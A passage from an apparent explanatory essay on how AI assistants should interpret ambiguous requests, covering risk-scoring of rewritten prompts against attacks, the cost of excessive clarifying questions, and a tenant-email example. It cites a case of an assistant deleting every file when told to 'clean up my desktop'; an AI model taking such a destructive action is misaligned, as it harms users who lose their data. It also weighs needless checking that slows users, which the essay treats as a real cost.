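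A developer could also use the rewrites only to score the risk, and send the answering model the user's own words when the score is low enough. This would keep the system's guess about the user's purpose out of the request. It might stop fewer attacks, since the rewrites' blunter wording is part of why the answering model refuses.

### The case for interpreting freely

All these checks treat added interpretation as a risk, but an assistant that adds none can do just as much harm. In OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes every file, which fits the literal instruction. To avoid the mistake, the assistant has to infer that the user wants to keep their files, even though the user never said so.

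That inference limits what the assistant may do, so it does little harm if it is wrong. A user who wanted an empty desktop can ask again. An inference that gives the assistant more freedom, such as "the user no longer needs these files", can do much more harm. It therefore seems reasonable to let assistants assume limits fairly freely but require them to ask before assuming permissions.

Every check also takes up the user's time. In its release notes, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking partly for delivering what people ask for "with less back and forth", which the participants who disliked checking every step would probably welcome. With many requests, a mistake is easy to correct. A tenant who asks for a shorter email can read the result in less time than it takes to answer two questions about its tone, and can ask for another version.

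In that case, the assistant could write the friendly email without asking, as long as it tells the tenant, "I took out the dates and assumed you want to stay on good terms." The tenant still has the draft and can put the dates back. If the assistant will send the email itself, it should ask first, because otherwise the landlord would get the version without the dates before the tenant reads the note.
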